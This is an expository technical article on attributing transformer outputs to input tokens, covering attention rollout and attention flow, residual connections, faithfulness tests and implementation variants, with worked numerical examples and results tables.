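# Combining attention maps with residual connections to attribute transformer outputs to input tokens

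## Attention matrices, skip connections and the problem of tracing tokens

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words in text and small patches in images. It assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and revises those vectors in a stack of layers. It then uses the final vectors to make a prediction, such as the next word of a text or the sentiment of a film review. Nearly all current large language models are transformers.

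Attribution means estimating how much each input token contributed to such a prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the common form: a list of scores $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one real number per input token, where $a_i$ estimates the importance of token $i$ to the model's prediction. Some methods get the scores by deleting tokens and recording how the output changes. Others use gradients, or attention weights, the numbers that govern how a transformer mixes its tokens. Attention weights are convenient because the model computes them anyway and they already form a table with tokens along both sides. But they cover only one of two routes through a layer. The other is the skip connection, or residual connection, which adds each token's old vector, unchanged, to attention's output. An attribution method that starts from attention has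 to account for this connection too.

### One layer, step by step

The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, as a row of $d$ numbers. An attention head, the basic unit of the mechanism, multiplies each $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value (bias terms omitted):

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

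The dot product of a query with a key gives a score for that pair of positions, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. The table of weights is the attention matrix $A$. Row $i$ gives the distribution of token $i$'s attention over all tokens. The matrix is row-stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and each row sums to one. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so everything above the diagonal of $A$ is zero.

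The head then takes a weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. A layer has several heads running in parallel (eight in the original model, each working with 64 numbers out of 512). Vaswani and colleagues joined the heads' results end to end and multiplied them by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this is the same as giving each head its own slice $W_O^{h}$ of that matrix and adding up the results. The whole attention step at position $i$ is then a double sum over heads $h$ and tokens $j$:

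$$\text{ATTN}_i(X) = \sum_h \sum_j A^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this form. Token $j$ adds a vector to position $i$, so a large attention weight on a short vector may add very little. Each layer also has one attention matrix per head. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), which introduced attention rollout, averages these matrices. Here, $A$ without a head index denotes that average, which ignores differences in how the heads transform their vectors.

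Next comes the skip connection, which adds $x_i$ to $\text{ATTN}_i(X)$, and then layer normalisation, which rescales the result:

$$\text{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The mean $m(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$ are taken over the entries of the single vector $y$; $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Last is a small feed-forward network, applied at each position separately, with a skip connection and normalisation of its own:

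$$\text{FFN}(z) = \max(0,\, zW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

Most attention-based methods leave out the feed-forward network because it does not move information between positions. This omission matters because the network is non-linear, so it can amplify one token's share of a mixed vector and suppress another's. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) observes that the feed-forward network also contains most of an encoder's parameters.

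### Post-norm and pre-norm models

The original transformer normalises after the addition. With that choice, known as post-norm, the layer is

$$z_i = \text{LN}\big(x_i + \text{ATTN}_i(X)\big), \qquad x_i' = \text{LN}\big(z_i + \text{FFN}(z_i)\big)$$

The best-known post-norm model is BERT, a text encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained at Google. Its base version has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers, and a good deal of attribution research uses it. BERT adds special tokens to the text. A classification token (CLS) starts every input, and the classifier uses its final vector as a summary of the whole sequence. A separator token (SEP) marks the boundary between two sentences, and a mask token replaces words that the model must guess during training. CLS matters most for attribution because only its position feeds the classifier directly, so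 one needs the row for CLS to explain a classification. SEP and CLS can also receive a lot of attention themselves, which makes it harder to tell which words mattered.

Pre-norm models normalise the input of each sublayer and leave the sum alone:

$$z_i = x_i + \text{ATTN}_i\big(\text{LN}(X)\big), \qquad x_i' = z_i + \text{FFN}\big(\text{LN}(z_i)\big)$$

Pre-norm models apply one further normalisation after the last layer, as Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. These models are easier to train, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the language models GPT-3 and PaLM as examples. The standard vision transformer, which also has a classification token, is pre-norm as well. Some recent models normalise both the input and the output of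 each sublayer, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) calls Peri-LN.

The difference matters for attribution because it changes what the skip connections carry. In a pre-norm model, the vector at a position is a running sum of the original embedding and the output of every sublayer so far. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. In a post-norm model, each normalisation rescales everything accumulated up to that point, so the stream is a plain sum only within a sublayer. According to *Peri-LN* (2025), the vectors stay at a mostly constant size through a post-norm model but can grow exponentially with depth in a pre-norm one. A balance between attention and the skip connection that suits BERT may therefore not suit a current language model.

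### Why one attention map is not an attribution

In the first layer, $x_j$ is the embedding of input token $j$, so $A_{ij}$ measures attention to that token. From the second layer on, the vector at position $j$ already mixes information from different tokens. Suppose the input contains "the key to the cabinets", and in layer 2 the final position gives nearly all its attention to the position of "cabinets". If layer 1 has copied much of "key" into that position, some of the attribution should go to "key", but the layer 2 map does not show this. That share depends on what attention added in layer 1 and how much of the original "cabinets" vector the skip connection preserved.

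The mixing is heavy in practice. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, ran 408 sentence pairs through BERT-base and used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each later vector. A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after one layer, 14.4% after six and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. Although most of a vector's content typically came from other tokens by then, a learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search still recovered the original token for 93% of last-layer vectors.

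Abnar and Zuidema found that attention maps tracked the importance of input words much less closely after the first layer. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then compared the CLS row of each layer's attention matrix with the effect of removing each word. The average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences was 0.69 in layer 1, then 0.10, −0.11, −0.09, 0.20 and 0.29 in the layers above. The correlations varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations from 0.27 to 0.52.

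Brunner and colleagues proved that, even within a single layer, a head's output does not determine its attention weights if the input is long enough. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors $x_j W_V W_O$, so that the head's output is $AT$. In BERT-base, $W_V$ projects each token's vector to 64 dimensions, so $T$ has rank at most 64. With more than 65 tokens, there must be a non-zero vector $u$ whose entries sum to zero and for which $uT = 0$. Adding a small enough multiple of $u$ to any row of $A$ leaves the output unchanged. The row still sums to one, and its entries stay positive because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Infinitely many attention matrices therefore give the same output. The proof shows that these matrices have the same effect on later layers, but not that the trained head could have computed any besides its own.

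Findings like these are part of a wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that attention weights often fail to correlate with gradient-based importance and that very different weights can give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how explanation is defined, and that the substitute weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that no theory had settled the dispute.

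Tracing tokens through the whole stack is a narrower problem than that, and any rule for it has to make two choices. Inside a layer, it must combine the attention matrix with the skip connection. If the identity matrix $I$ (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) stands for every token keeping its own vector, the simplest combination is

$$(1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha A$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention share, the weight given to attention. Across layers, the rule must turn a stack of such matrices into a single table that runs from the last layer back to the input. Attention rollout sets $\alpha$ to one half and multiplies the matrices.

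### How to test an attribution

An attribution rule can produce sensible-looking scores and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An attribution is faithful if its scores match what the output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluators should not use human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who could already tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need it. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a counterexample can always be found, and finding another tells us little.

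Most tests remove part of the input and record what happens. The simplest is blank-out, the measure behind Abnar and Zuidema's correlations above. It replaces one token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word and records the fall in the probability $p$ of the correct class:

$$b_i = p(x) - p(x \text{ with token } i \text{ replaced})$$

Blank-out can make two words look unimportant when they carry the same clue, because removing either one alone may not change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this family of tests to an assumption that parts of the input contribute independently, which they decline to endorse.

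Gradient saliency measures, without removing any tokens, how sensitive the output $f$ is to a tiny change in a token's embedding. The score is the length of the gradient, $\lVert \partial f / \partial x_i \rVert_2$. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the embedding. Researchers have often used gradients to evaluate attention-based scores, but agreement with one gradient method is weak evidence for a score, because different gradient methods disagree considerably with one another, as *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* cautions.

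To compare an attribution with blank-out or gradient scores, researchers usually compute Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the tokens by each set of scores and let $d_i$ be the difference between token $i$'s two ranks. With no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Only the order counts. An attribution that gives one token 90% of the credit and another that gives it 20% can have the same $\rho$.

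Other measures remove several tokens together. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, take the set $r$ of top-scoring tokens and define

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $p$ is now the probability of the class the model originally predicted, $x \setminus r$ is the input without the top tokens, and $p(r)$ is the probability when the model gets those tokens alone. High comprehensiveness is good, because taking the important tokens away should hurt. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because those tokens should be nearly enough by themselves.

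Both measures depend on how many tokens go into $r$. A perturbation curve avoids fixing that number by plotting the model's output as tokens are removed in order of importance. If the ranking is faithful, the curve falls steeply when the most important tokens are removed first and stays flat for a long time when the least important are removed first. DeYoung and colleagues reduce the curve to one number by averaging the drop in output over removals of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

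Results on film reviews show why plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests. The model had an attention layer on top of BERT and a recurrent network. Its attention weights matched the passages marked by human annotators better than scores from LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.417 for attention and 0.280 for LIME. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores.

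Removal tests can mislead because a sentence with half its words missing is unlike the model's training data, so part of any measured drop may come from the strangeness of the input. The ranking of attribution rules can also depend on which test is used. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a case in which the explanations that needed the fewest deletions to flip a decision had the worst sufficiency.

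## Attention rollout: add the identity matrix, then multiply

Attention rollout combines the attention matrices from one run of a model into a single table of scores, without computing gradients or deleting tokens. Abnar and Zuidema apply a simplified formula for one layer to every layer in turn.

### From one layer to the full rule

Stack the token vectors entering layer $l$ as the rows of a table $V_l$. Abnar and Zuidema write the attention step, skip connection included, as

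$$V_{l+1} = V_l + A_l V_l = (I + A_l)\,V_l$$

Rollout leaves out the heads' value and output matrices, layer normalisation and the feed-forward network. It treats attention as a weighted sum of the tokens' unchanged vectors. The paper advises caution about the scores because of simplifications like these.

Every row of $A_l$ sums to one, and so does every row of $I$, so the rows of $I + A_l$ sum to two. Dividing by two makes each row a set of shares again:

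$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(I + A_l)$$

The factor of one half makes each row sum to 1, but this doesn't show whether it suits a trained layer. The diagonal entry for token $i$ is $\tfrac12(1 + A_{ii})$, where $A_{ii}$ is the token's attention to itself. Under rollout, every token therefore keeps at least half of its old content in every layer, whatever the attention weights are.

Averaging the heads to get $A_l$ doesn't affect the division by two, because an average of row-stochastic matrices is also row-stochastic. The last step is to multiply the layers together:

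$$R_L = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

In the product, the later layer's matrix goes on the left. Row $i$ of $\hat{A}_L$ contains the weights that connect position $i$ in the last layer to the positions one layer down, and each of those positions has its own row in $\hat{A}_{L-1}$. Row $i$ of $R_L$ therefore gives one attribution score per input token for the final vector at position $i$. The scores are nonnegative and sum to one.

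For a text classifier, one reads the token scores from the CLS row. For an image classifier, one also drops CLS's score for itself, arranges the remaining scores in the patch grid, and enlarges the grid into a heat map. One can compute the CLS row without the full table by starting with the CLS row of $\hat{A}_L$ and multiplying it by one matrix at a time, which takes about $n^2$ multiplications per layer for $n$ tokens. A 12-layer vision transformer with 196 patches and a classification token needs fewer than half a million, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model.

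### Why multiplying adds up the paths

Abnar and Zuidema treat the model as a graph with a node for each token at every layer. Edges weighted by $\hat{A}_l$ connect each node to all the nodes one layer down. They interpret an edge's weight as the proportion of information that passes along it. The amount that passes along a path is then the product of its edge weights, and the total between two nodes is the sum over all paths between them.

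Matrix multiplication computes this sum. With two layers,

$$(\hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1)_{ij} = \sum_k (\hat{A}_2)_{ik}\,(\hat{A}_1)_{kj}$$

and each term is one path, from token $i$ at the top through token $k$ in the middle to input token $j$. Multiplying by a third matrix extends every path by one edge and adds up the results, and so on down the stack. There are $n^{L-1}$ paths between any final position and any input token. For 197 tokens and 12 layers that is more than $10^{25}$, so listing them would be hopeless, but eleven multiplications cover them all.

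In a blog post about the method, Abnar gives an example from the verb-number task, "the key to the cabinets" followed by a placeholder for the verb. In layer 1 the verb's position attends mostly to "key", and in layer 3 CLS attends mostly to the verb's position. Rollout attributes influence to "key" through a path that uses attention in layer 3, the skip connection in layer 2 and attention in layer 1. The last layer's attention alone suggests that every word mattered about equally, because CLS spreads its attention almost evenly there.

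The entry $(R_L)_{ij}$ is the probability that a random walk starting at token $i$ in the last layer ends at input token $j$. At each layer on the way down, the walk stays at the same position with probability 1/2 and otherwise jumps to a position drawn at random according to the current token's attention weights.

Rollout weights the skip connection and attention equally at every layer, which fixes part of the result in advance. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) expands the product into $2^L$ routes, each taking either the skip connection or attention at every layer, and groups them by their number of attention steps $k$. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ routes with $k$ steps, so rollout gives them a total weight of $\binom{L}{k}/2^L$. In a 12-layer model, routes with four to eight attention steps hold 85% of the weight, and routes with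 at most one hold 0.3%. These percentages are the same for every input and every 12-layer model. If a model did most of its useful mixing in one or two attention steps, rollout would still give most of the weight to routes with many more.

Liang and colleagues think this is a real problem in language models. Their rollout maps looked much the same for different texts, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens, such as the marker that opens the input. The terms with only one or two attention steps were more distinctive. They then trained an image classifier on maps from several language models and tested it on maps from another model, Qwen2-1.5b. The classifier correctly identified which text had produced a map 27.9% of the time with rollout maps, 52.6% with the one-step term alone and 76.5% with the three-step term. These results are evidence that rollout loses information about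 the text. They are weaker evidence that the terms with fewer attention steps give better attributions, because a map can be distinctive without being faithful.

### A worked example with three tokens

Take a model with two layers, and suppose the attention matrix in layer 1 is

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.45 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2 the first token's row is $(0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.7)$. We want the attribution for the first token's final vector, so we need only this row of layer 2.

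Adding the identity and halving gives

$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.1 & 0.225 & 0.675 \end{pmatrix}$$

and turns the layer 2 row into $(0.55,\ 0.1,\ 0.35)$. Multiplying that row by the matrix gives, for the first input token,

$$0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.35 \times 0.1 = 0.370$$

The same calculation for the second and third tokens gives 0.334 and 0.296.

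Without the skip connection (attention share $\alpha = 1$), multiplying the attention weights gives $(0.180,\ 0.535,\ 0.285)$. The first token falls from the highest score to the lowest, and the second gets more than half of the credit. The third token has the highest weight in the raw layer 2 row, so the top token is different under each of the three methods.

Splitting the rollout scores by route shows where the difference comes from:

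| Route | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connection in both layers | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention in layer 1 only | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Attention in layer 2 only | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.175 |
| Attention in both layers | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.071 |
| Total | 0.370 | 0.334 | 0.296 |

The first token scores highest only because of the 0.250 in the top line. Without it, the token would score 0.120, far below the others. That 0.250 is one half times one half, whatever the attention weights are. In a deeper model this route contributes much less (1/4096 with 12 layers), but the choice of $\alpha$ still sets the balance between short and long routes.

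### Leaving out the halves

Some papers multiply $I + A_l$ without dividing by two. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, do this, and so do Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*. The difference is a constant:

$$(I + A_L)\cdots(I + A_1) = 2^L\, \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

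In the example the scores become $(1.48,\ 1.335,\ 1.185)$, four times the earlier ones. With 12 layers the factor is 4,096. A constant factor doesn't change the order of the tokens or the ratios between their scores, and it cancels if the scores are rescaled to sum to one, as Im and colleagues do with the classification token's scores for the patches. Bao and colleagues don't rescale, but they use the product only to compute its stable rank, the sum of its squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. Scaling the matrix multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount, so the stable rank doesn't change.

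Things are different when the rows of the attention matrix don't sum to one. Many programs add the identity and then divide each row by its own sum. For ordinary attention that sum is always two, so this is the same as halving. But if row $i$ of $A$ sums to $s_i$, the divisor is $1 + s_i$, and the attention share in that row becomes

$$\alpha_i = \frac{s_i}{1 + s_i}$$

Each token now has its own attention share, and a change in one row affects every path through that token. The result is no longer a constant multiple of the unnormalised product, and even the order of the tokens can change. Trained attention never produces such rows by itself, but several common variants do because they modify the weights before adding the identity.

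### Variants in code and papers

The plain recipe is easy to find in software. The interpretation package InterpretDL averages the heads, adds the identity, divides each row by its sum and multiplies with the later layer on the left. The Keras tutorial *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) does the same. It also quotes the original vision transformer paper, which briefly describes its own use of rollout and mentions averaging the heads and multiplying the layers, but not adding the identity. Following that description literally could give a very different map, as the three-token example shows.

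Averaging the heads in each layer before multiplying across layers lets a path use any head in one layer and any head in the next, all with equal weight. Running rollout separately for each head number would assume that head 3 in one layer receives information only from head 3 in the layer below, but the architecture doesn't link heads that share a number. To study one head, Abnar and Zuidema therefore multiply that head's matrix in the layer of interest by the rollout of all the layers below, with their heads combined.

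Averaging gives every head equal weight, whether or not it matters to the prediction. *GMAR* (2025) criticizes rollout for this and uses gradients to weight the heads unequally. A cruder alternative is to keep only the largest or smallest attention weight across the heads for each pair of tokens. The readme of the code repository *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)* recommends taking the minimum, or taking the maximum and discarding low weights, because these seem to work better in practice. It provides example pictures but no measurements to support this.

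Taking the maximum or minimum across heads generally changes the row sums so that they no longer equal one. Suppose two heads give a token the rows $(0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2)$. Their maximum is $(0.6,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$, which sums to 1.4, so the attention share is 0.58 after adding the identity and normalising the row. Their minimum sums to 0.6, which gives an attention share of 0.375. In general, the maximum raises the share above one half and the minimum lowers it below one half. So when one of them produces a better-looking map, the cause may be mostly the changed balance between attention and the skip connection rather than which heads count.

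**Discarding low weights** is meant to remove noise. By default, the *AttentionRollout* class in the Python package PnPXAI takes the minimum over heads and then sets the lowest 90% of the weights to zero. For an image with 197 tokens, that removes about 34,900 of 38,800 weights. The code ranks all the weights in the matrix together, so a token whose attention is spread thinly can lose nearly all of its row, while a token with sharp attention loses little. A row left with a total weight of 0.3 ends up with an attention share of 0.23. These defaults differ greatly from the published rule, so results described only as "attention rollout" from a package may come from something quite different from the product of $\tfrac12(I + A_l)$.

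Rollout can also start at a later layer, an option that InterpretDL provides and Im and colleagues argue for. In DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, they found that the classification token's attention was noisy in the early layers, concentrated on the main object in the middle layers, and drifted towards parts of the background in the last layers. Full rollout therefore includes the early noise, and using only the last layer's attention is affected by the late drift. They multiply only layers 7 to 12, a range they chose by experiment, and report that this identifies useful patches more accurately than full rollout or the last layer alone. But the resulting scores refer to the vectors that enter layer 7, which already mix information from different patches. Reading them as patch scores assumes that each position still mainly represents its own patch halfway through the model.

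Some sources multiply the layers in reverse order, which looks more like a slip than a design choice. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the product as $\hat{A}_1\hat{A}_2\cdots\hat{A}_L$ and reads off the CLS row. PnPXAI multiplies each new layer on the right, which gives the same reversed product if the layers arrive from first to last. Because matrix multiplication depends on order, the attribution generally changes. In the three-token example, suppose the other two rows of layer 2 are $(0.3,\ 0.3,\ 0.4)$ and $(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.8)$. The reversed product then gives $(0.380,\ 0.260,\ 0.360)$ for the first token instead of $(0.370,\ 0.334,\ 0.296)$, which swaps the ranking of the second and third tokens. It follows the first token's attention in layer 1 and then applies layer 2 as if it came before layer 1, which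 never happens in the model.

Rollout can be applied directly only if every layer's attention matrix has the same tokens as its rows and columns. SegFormer, a vision model for dividing images into regions, reduces the number of keys and values in three of its four stages to save computation, which makes those attention matrices rectangular. *CanopyFormer* (2026), which uses SegFormer to map forest cover, therefore applies a gradient-weighted form of rollout only to the two blocks of the last stage, where the rows and columns are the same 64 tokens.

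Rollout has another problem in models that generate text. Their mask hides later tokens, so early tokens receive attention from more positions, and the first token can attend only to itself. A random walk that reaches the first token can therefore never leave it. Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout on a model without a mask, and they advise correcting for the number of tokens each position can see before applying it to a model with one. *DEX-AR* (2026) adapts rollout to models that write text about images, but its published formula doesn't include this correction. At each step of generation, it takes the newest token's row, keeps the scores for the image patches and adds them up over the whole answer.

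### What researchers use it for

Rollout still appears regularly in papers from 2025 and 2026, most often as a heat map of where an image model's attention leads. *Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* applies it to photographs of the retina. Two senior retinal specialists found the patterns in the maps clinically plausible for the cases the model had classified correctly. *Data-efficient image transformer for landscape character classification and visual comfort prediction* overlays rollout maps on pictures of hospital grounds to see whether vegetation, water or buildings received the most attention. Neither use tests whether the model's output depended on the highlighted regions. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) uses rollout more cautiously, treating the maps only as a rough check because attention is a noisy guide to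 what a model relies on. It applies rollout to CLIP, a model that links images and text, to see whether attention moves to an obstacle in front of a simulated racing car.

Rollout maps are also not class-specific, because the formula has no class term. A photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same scores whether the prediction being explained is "dog" or "cat". *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) still uses rollout on a set of bird photographs, because each contains only one labelled object, and adds a gradient-weighted method to produce maps for particular classes.

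Chen and colleagues trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa to detect biased news sentences, then applied rollout to the models. They compared the scores from rollout, last-layer attention and a gradient-weighted method with the words that expert annotators had marked as biased. No method was best across all the models. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, and the researchers tested faithfulness separately.

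More recently, Im and colleagues used their shortened rollout to choose which parts of an image a small device should send to a large model on a server. The device runs DeiT-Tiny, ranks the patches by their rollout scores, and sends compressed data for the top patches until their scores add up to a chosen threshold. Rollout suits this job because it needs no gradients, which would require extra memory and computation on the device for every image. This application also tests the scores more strictly than looking at a heat map does, since a bad ranking lowers the server's accuracy. Full rollout's maps look well centred on the object, but it gives lower accuracy than last-layer attention unless the device sends only a small fraction of the patches.

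Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, uses rollout as a training target, which is possible because the whole calculation is differentiable. Knights trained the attention weights of a standard vision transformer on 10,000 images to bring its rollout maps closer to records of where people look. A second term in the training objective kept the final classification vector close to the original model's. On all five measures, the resulting maps matched human gaze better than those of the original model or of a control trained on shuffled gaze records, and classification accuracy held steady. This result is somewhat awkward for rollout as an explanation, because the experiment doesn't show whether the model now relies on different parts of the images and classifies them equally well, or whether training moved the rollout map a fair way without much changing what the prediction depends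 on.

Bao and colleagues use the rollout matrix to study how a transformer forecasts unfamiliar dynamical systems, rather than for attribution. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to forecast one system, then gave it data from others, including versions of a standard chaotic system with 3 to 25 variables. The stable rank of the average rollout matrix rose with the dimension of the new system's behaviour, which they take as a sign that the model estimates this dimension from its input data.

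Other researchers keep rollout's multiplication but change the tables being multiplied. The attribution method GlobEnc, for example, builds each layer's table from the lengths of the vectors that tokens pass to one another, already adjusted for the skip connection and layer normalisation. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses GlobEnc's scores to shorten prompts by dropping unimportant tokens.

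## Attention flow: maximum flow in place of multiplication

Rollout treats attention weights as proportions and multiplies them, so a path with two edges of 0.3 lets 9% through. Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in the same paper, treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, so the same path can carry 0.3. The attribution score is the most that the whole network could carry between a token in a later layer and an input token.

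### Capacities, conservation and shared edges

A flow network is a directed graph in which every edge from node $u$ to node $v$ has a capacity $c_{uv}$. One node is the source $s$ and another is the target $t$. A flow assigns an amount $f_{uv}$ to every edge, subject to two conditions:

$$0 \le f_{uv} \le c_{uv}, \qquad \sum_u f_{uv} = \sum_w f_{vw} \ \text{ for every } v \ne s, t$$

No edge may carry more flow than its capacity, and the flow into each intermediate node must equal the flow out of it (conservation). The maximum flow is the largest total flow that can leave the source under these conditions. The problem dates from the 1950s, when it was used to model railway traffic, and many standard algorithms solve it.

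Attention flow uses the same graph as rollout, with the entries of $\hat{A}_l$ as edge capacities. The source is a token in a later layer, such as CLS in the last layer, and the target is one input token, so each input token requires its own maximum-flow calculation.

A path can carry only as much flow as its smallest edge allows. Flows along paths with no edges in common can be added, but overlapping paths must split the capacity of the edges they share. Suppose an edge of capacity 0.2 leads to a node with two separate routes to the target, each with capacity 0.3. Either path could carry 0.2 on its own, but together they can carry only 0.2 because both begin with the same edge. Adding up the smallest capacity on every path would therefore overstate the total flow.

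### The three-token example again

In the earlier example, the first token's row in layer 2 was $(0.55,\ 0.1,\ 0.35)$ after adding the identity and halving. Each path to an input token goes through one of three middle tokens and has two edges. No two paths to the same input share an edge here, so the maximum flow is just the sum of the minimums:

| Path through | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
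|---|---|---|---|
| Middle token 1 | min(0.55, 0.6) = 0.55 | min(0.55, 0.3) = 0.30 | min(0.55, 0.1) = 0.10 |
| Middle token 2 | min(0.1, 0.05) = 0.05 | min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.10 | min(0.1, 0.05) = 0.05 |
| Middle token 3 | min(0.35, 0.1) = 0.10 | min(0.35, 0.225) = 0.225 | min(0.35, 0.675) = 0.35 |
| Maximum flow | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.50 |

The tokens rank in the same order as under rollout, which gave 0.370, 0.334 and 0.296. The flows add up to 1.825 rather than 1 because each is calculated separately, using the full capacity of the network.

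Attention flow depends on the attention share $\alpha$, as rollout does. Without the skip connection ($\alpha = 1$), the flows become 0.40, 0.75 and 0.55, and the first token again drops from first place to last. Using $I + A_l$ as capacities, without dividing by two, doubles every flow regardless of the number of layers. The ranking therefore depends on the equal weighting of attention and the skip connection, but not on the division by two.

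In a deep model, the skip connection's effect lasts longer under attention flow than under rollout. The path that stays at one position has a capacity of at least one half in every layer, so a token's flow to its own input never falls below one half. Under rollout, that path's weight can halve with every layer.

The flow to input token $j$ also can't exceed the total capacity of the edges leaving the source, which is 1, or of those entering the token, which is $\tfrac12\big(1 + \sum_k (A_1)_{kj}\big)$. It reaches the smaller of these limits if the layers in between have enough capacity. Every token that received a total attention of at least 1 in the first layer then gets the same score, 1. Abnar and Zuidema saw a milder version of this flattening in their examples, where flow spread its scores over a set of the most attended tokens and rollout distinguished between tokens more sharply.

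### Running costs

Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of rollout as $O(dn^2)$ and of flow as $O(d^2n^4)$, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. Doubling the input length multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, the expression for rollout comes to less than half a million and the one for flow to about 217 billion. Both expressions describe how computation grows, so these figures are not running times.

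The gap is smaller in practice, at least for short inputs. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, timed both rules on one short sentence and got 0.154 seconds for rollout and 2.301 seconds for their version of flow. The newest maximum flow algorithms run in time almost proportional to the number of edges, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht still expect long inputs to take a lot of computation. *FlowPrune* reduces the computation by pruning the attention graph before computing the flow.

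### The 2020 experiment

Abnar and Zuidema tested both rules on their verb-number model, which has eight heads per layer, uses vectors of 128 numbers, and was correct 96% of the time. The table gives the average rank correlations of each rule's CLS row with blank-out scores and with input gradients, on the same 2,000 sentences as before. For rollout and flow, the layer shown is where tracing back to the input starts.

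| Compared with | Method | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
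| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

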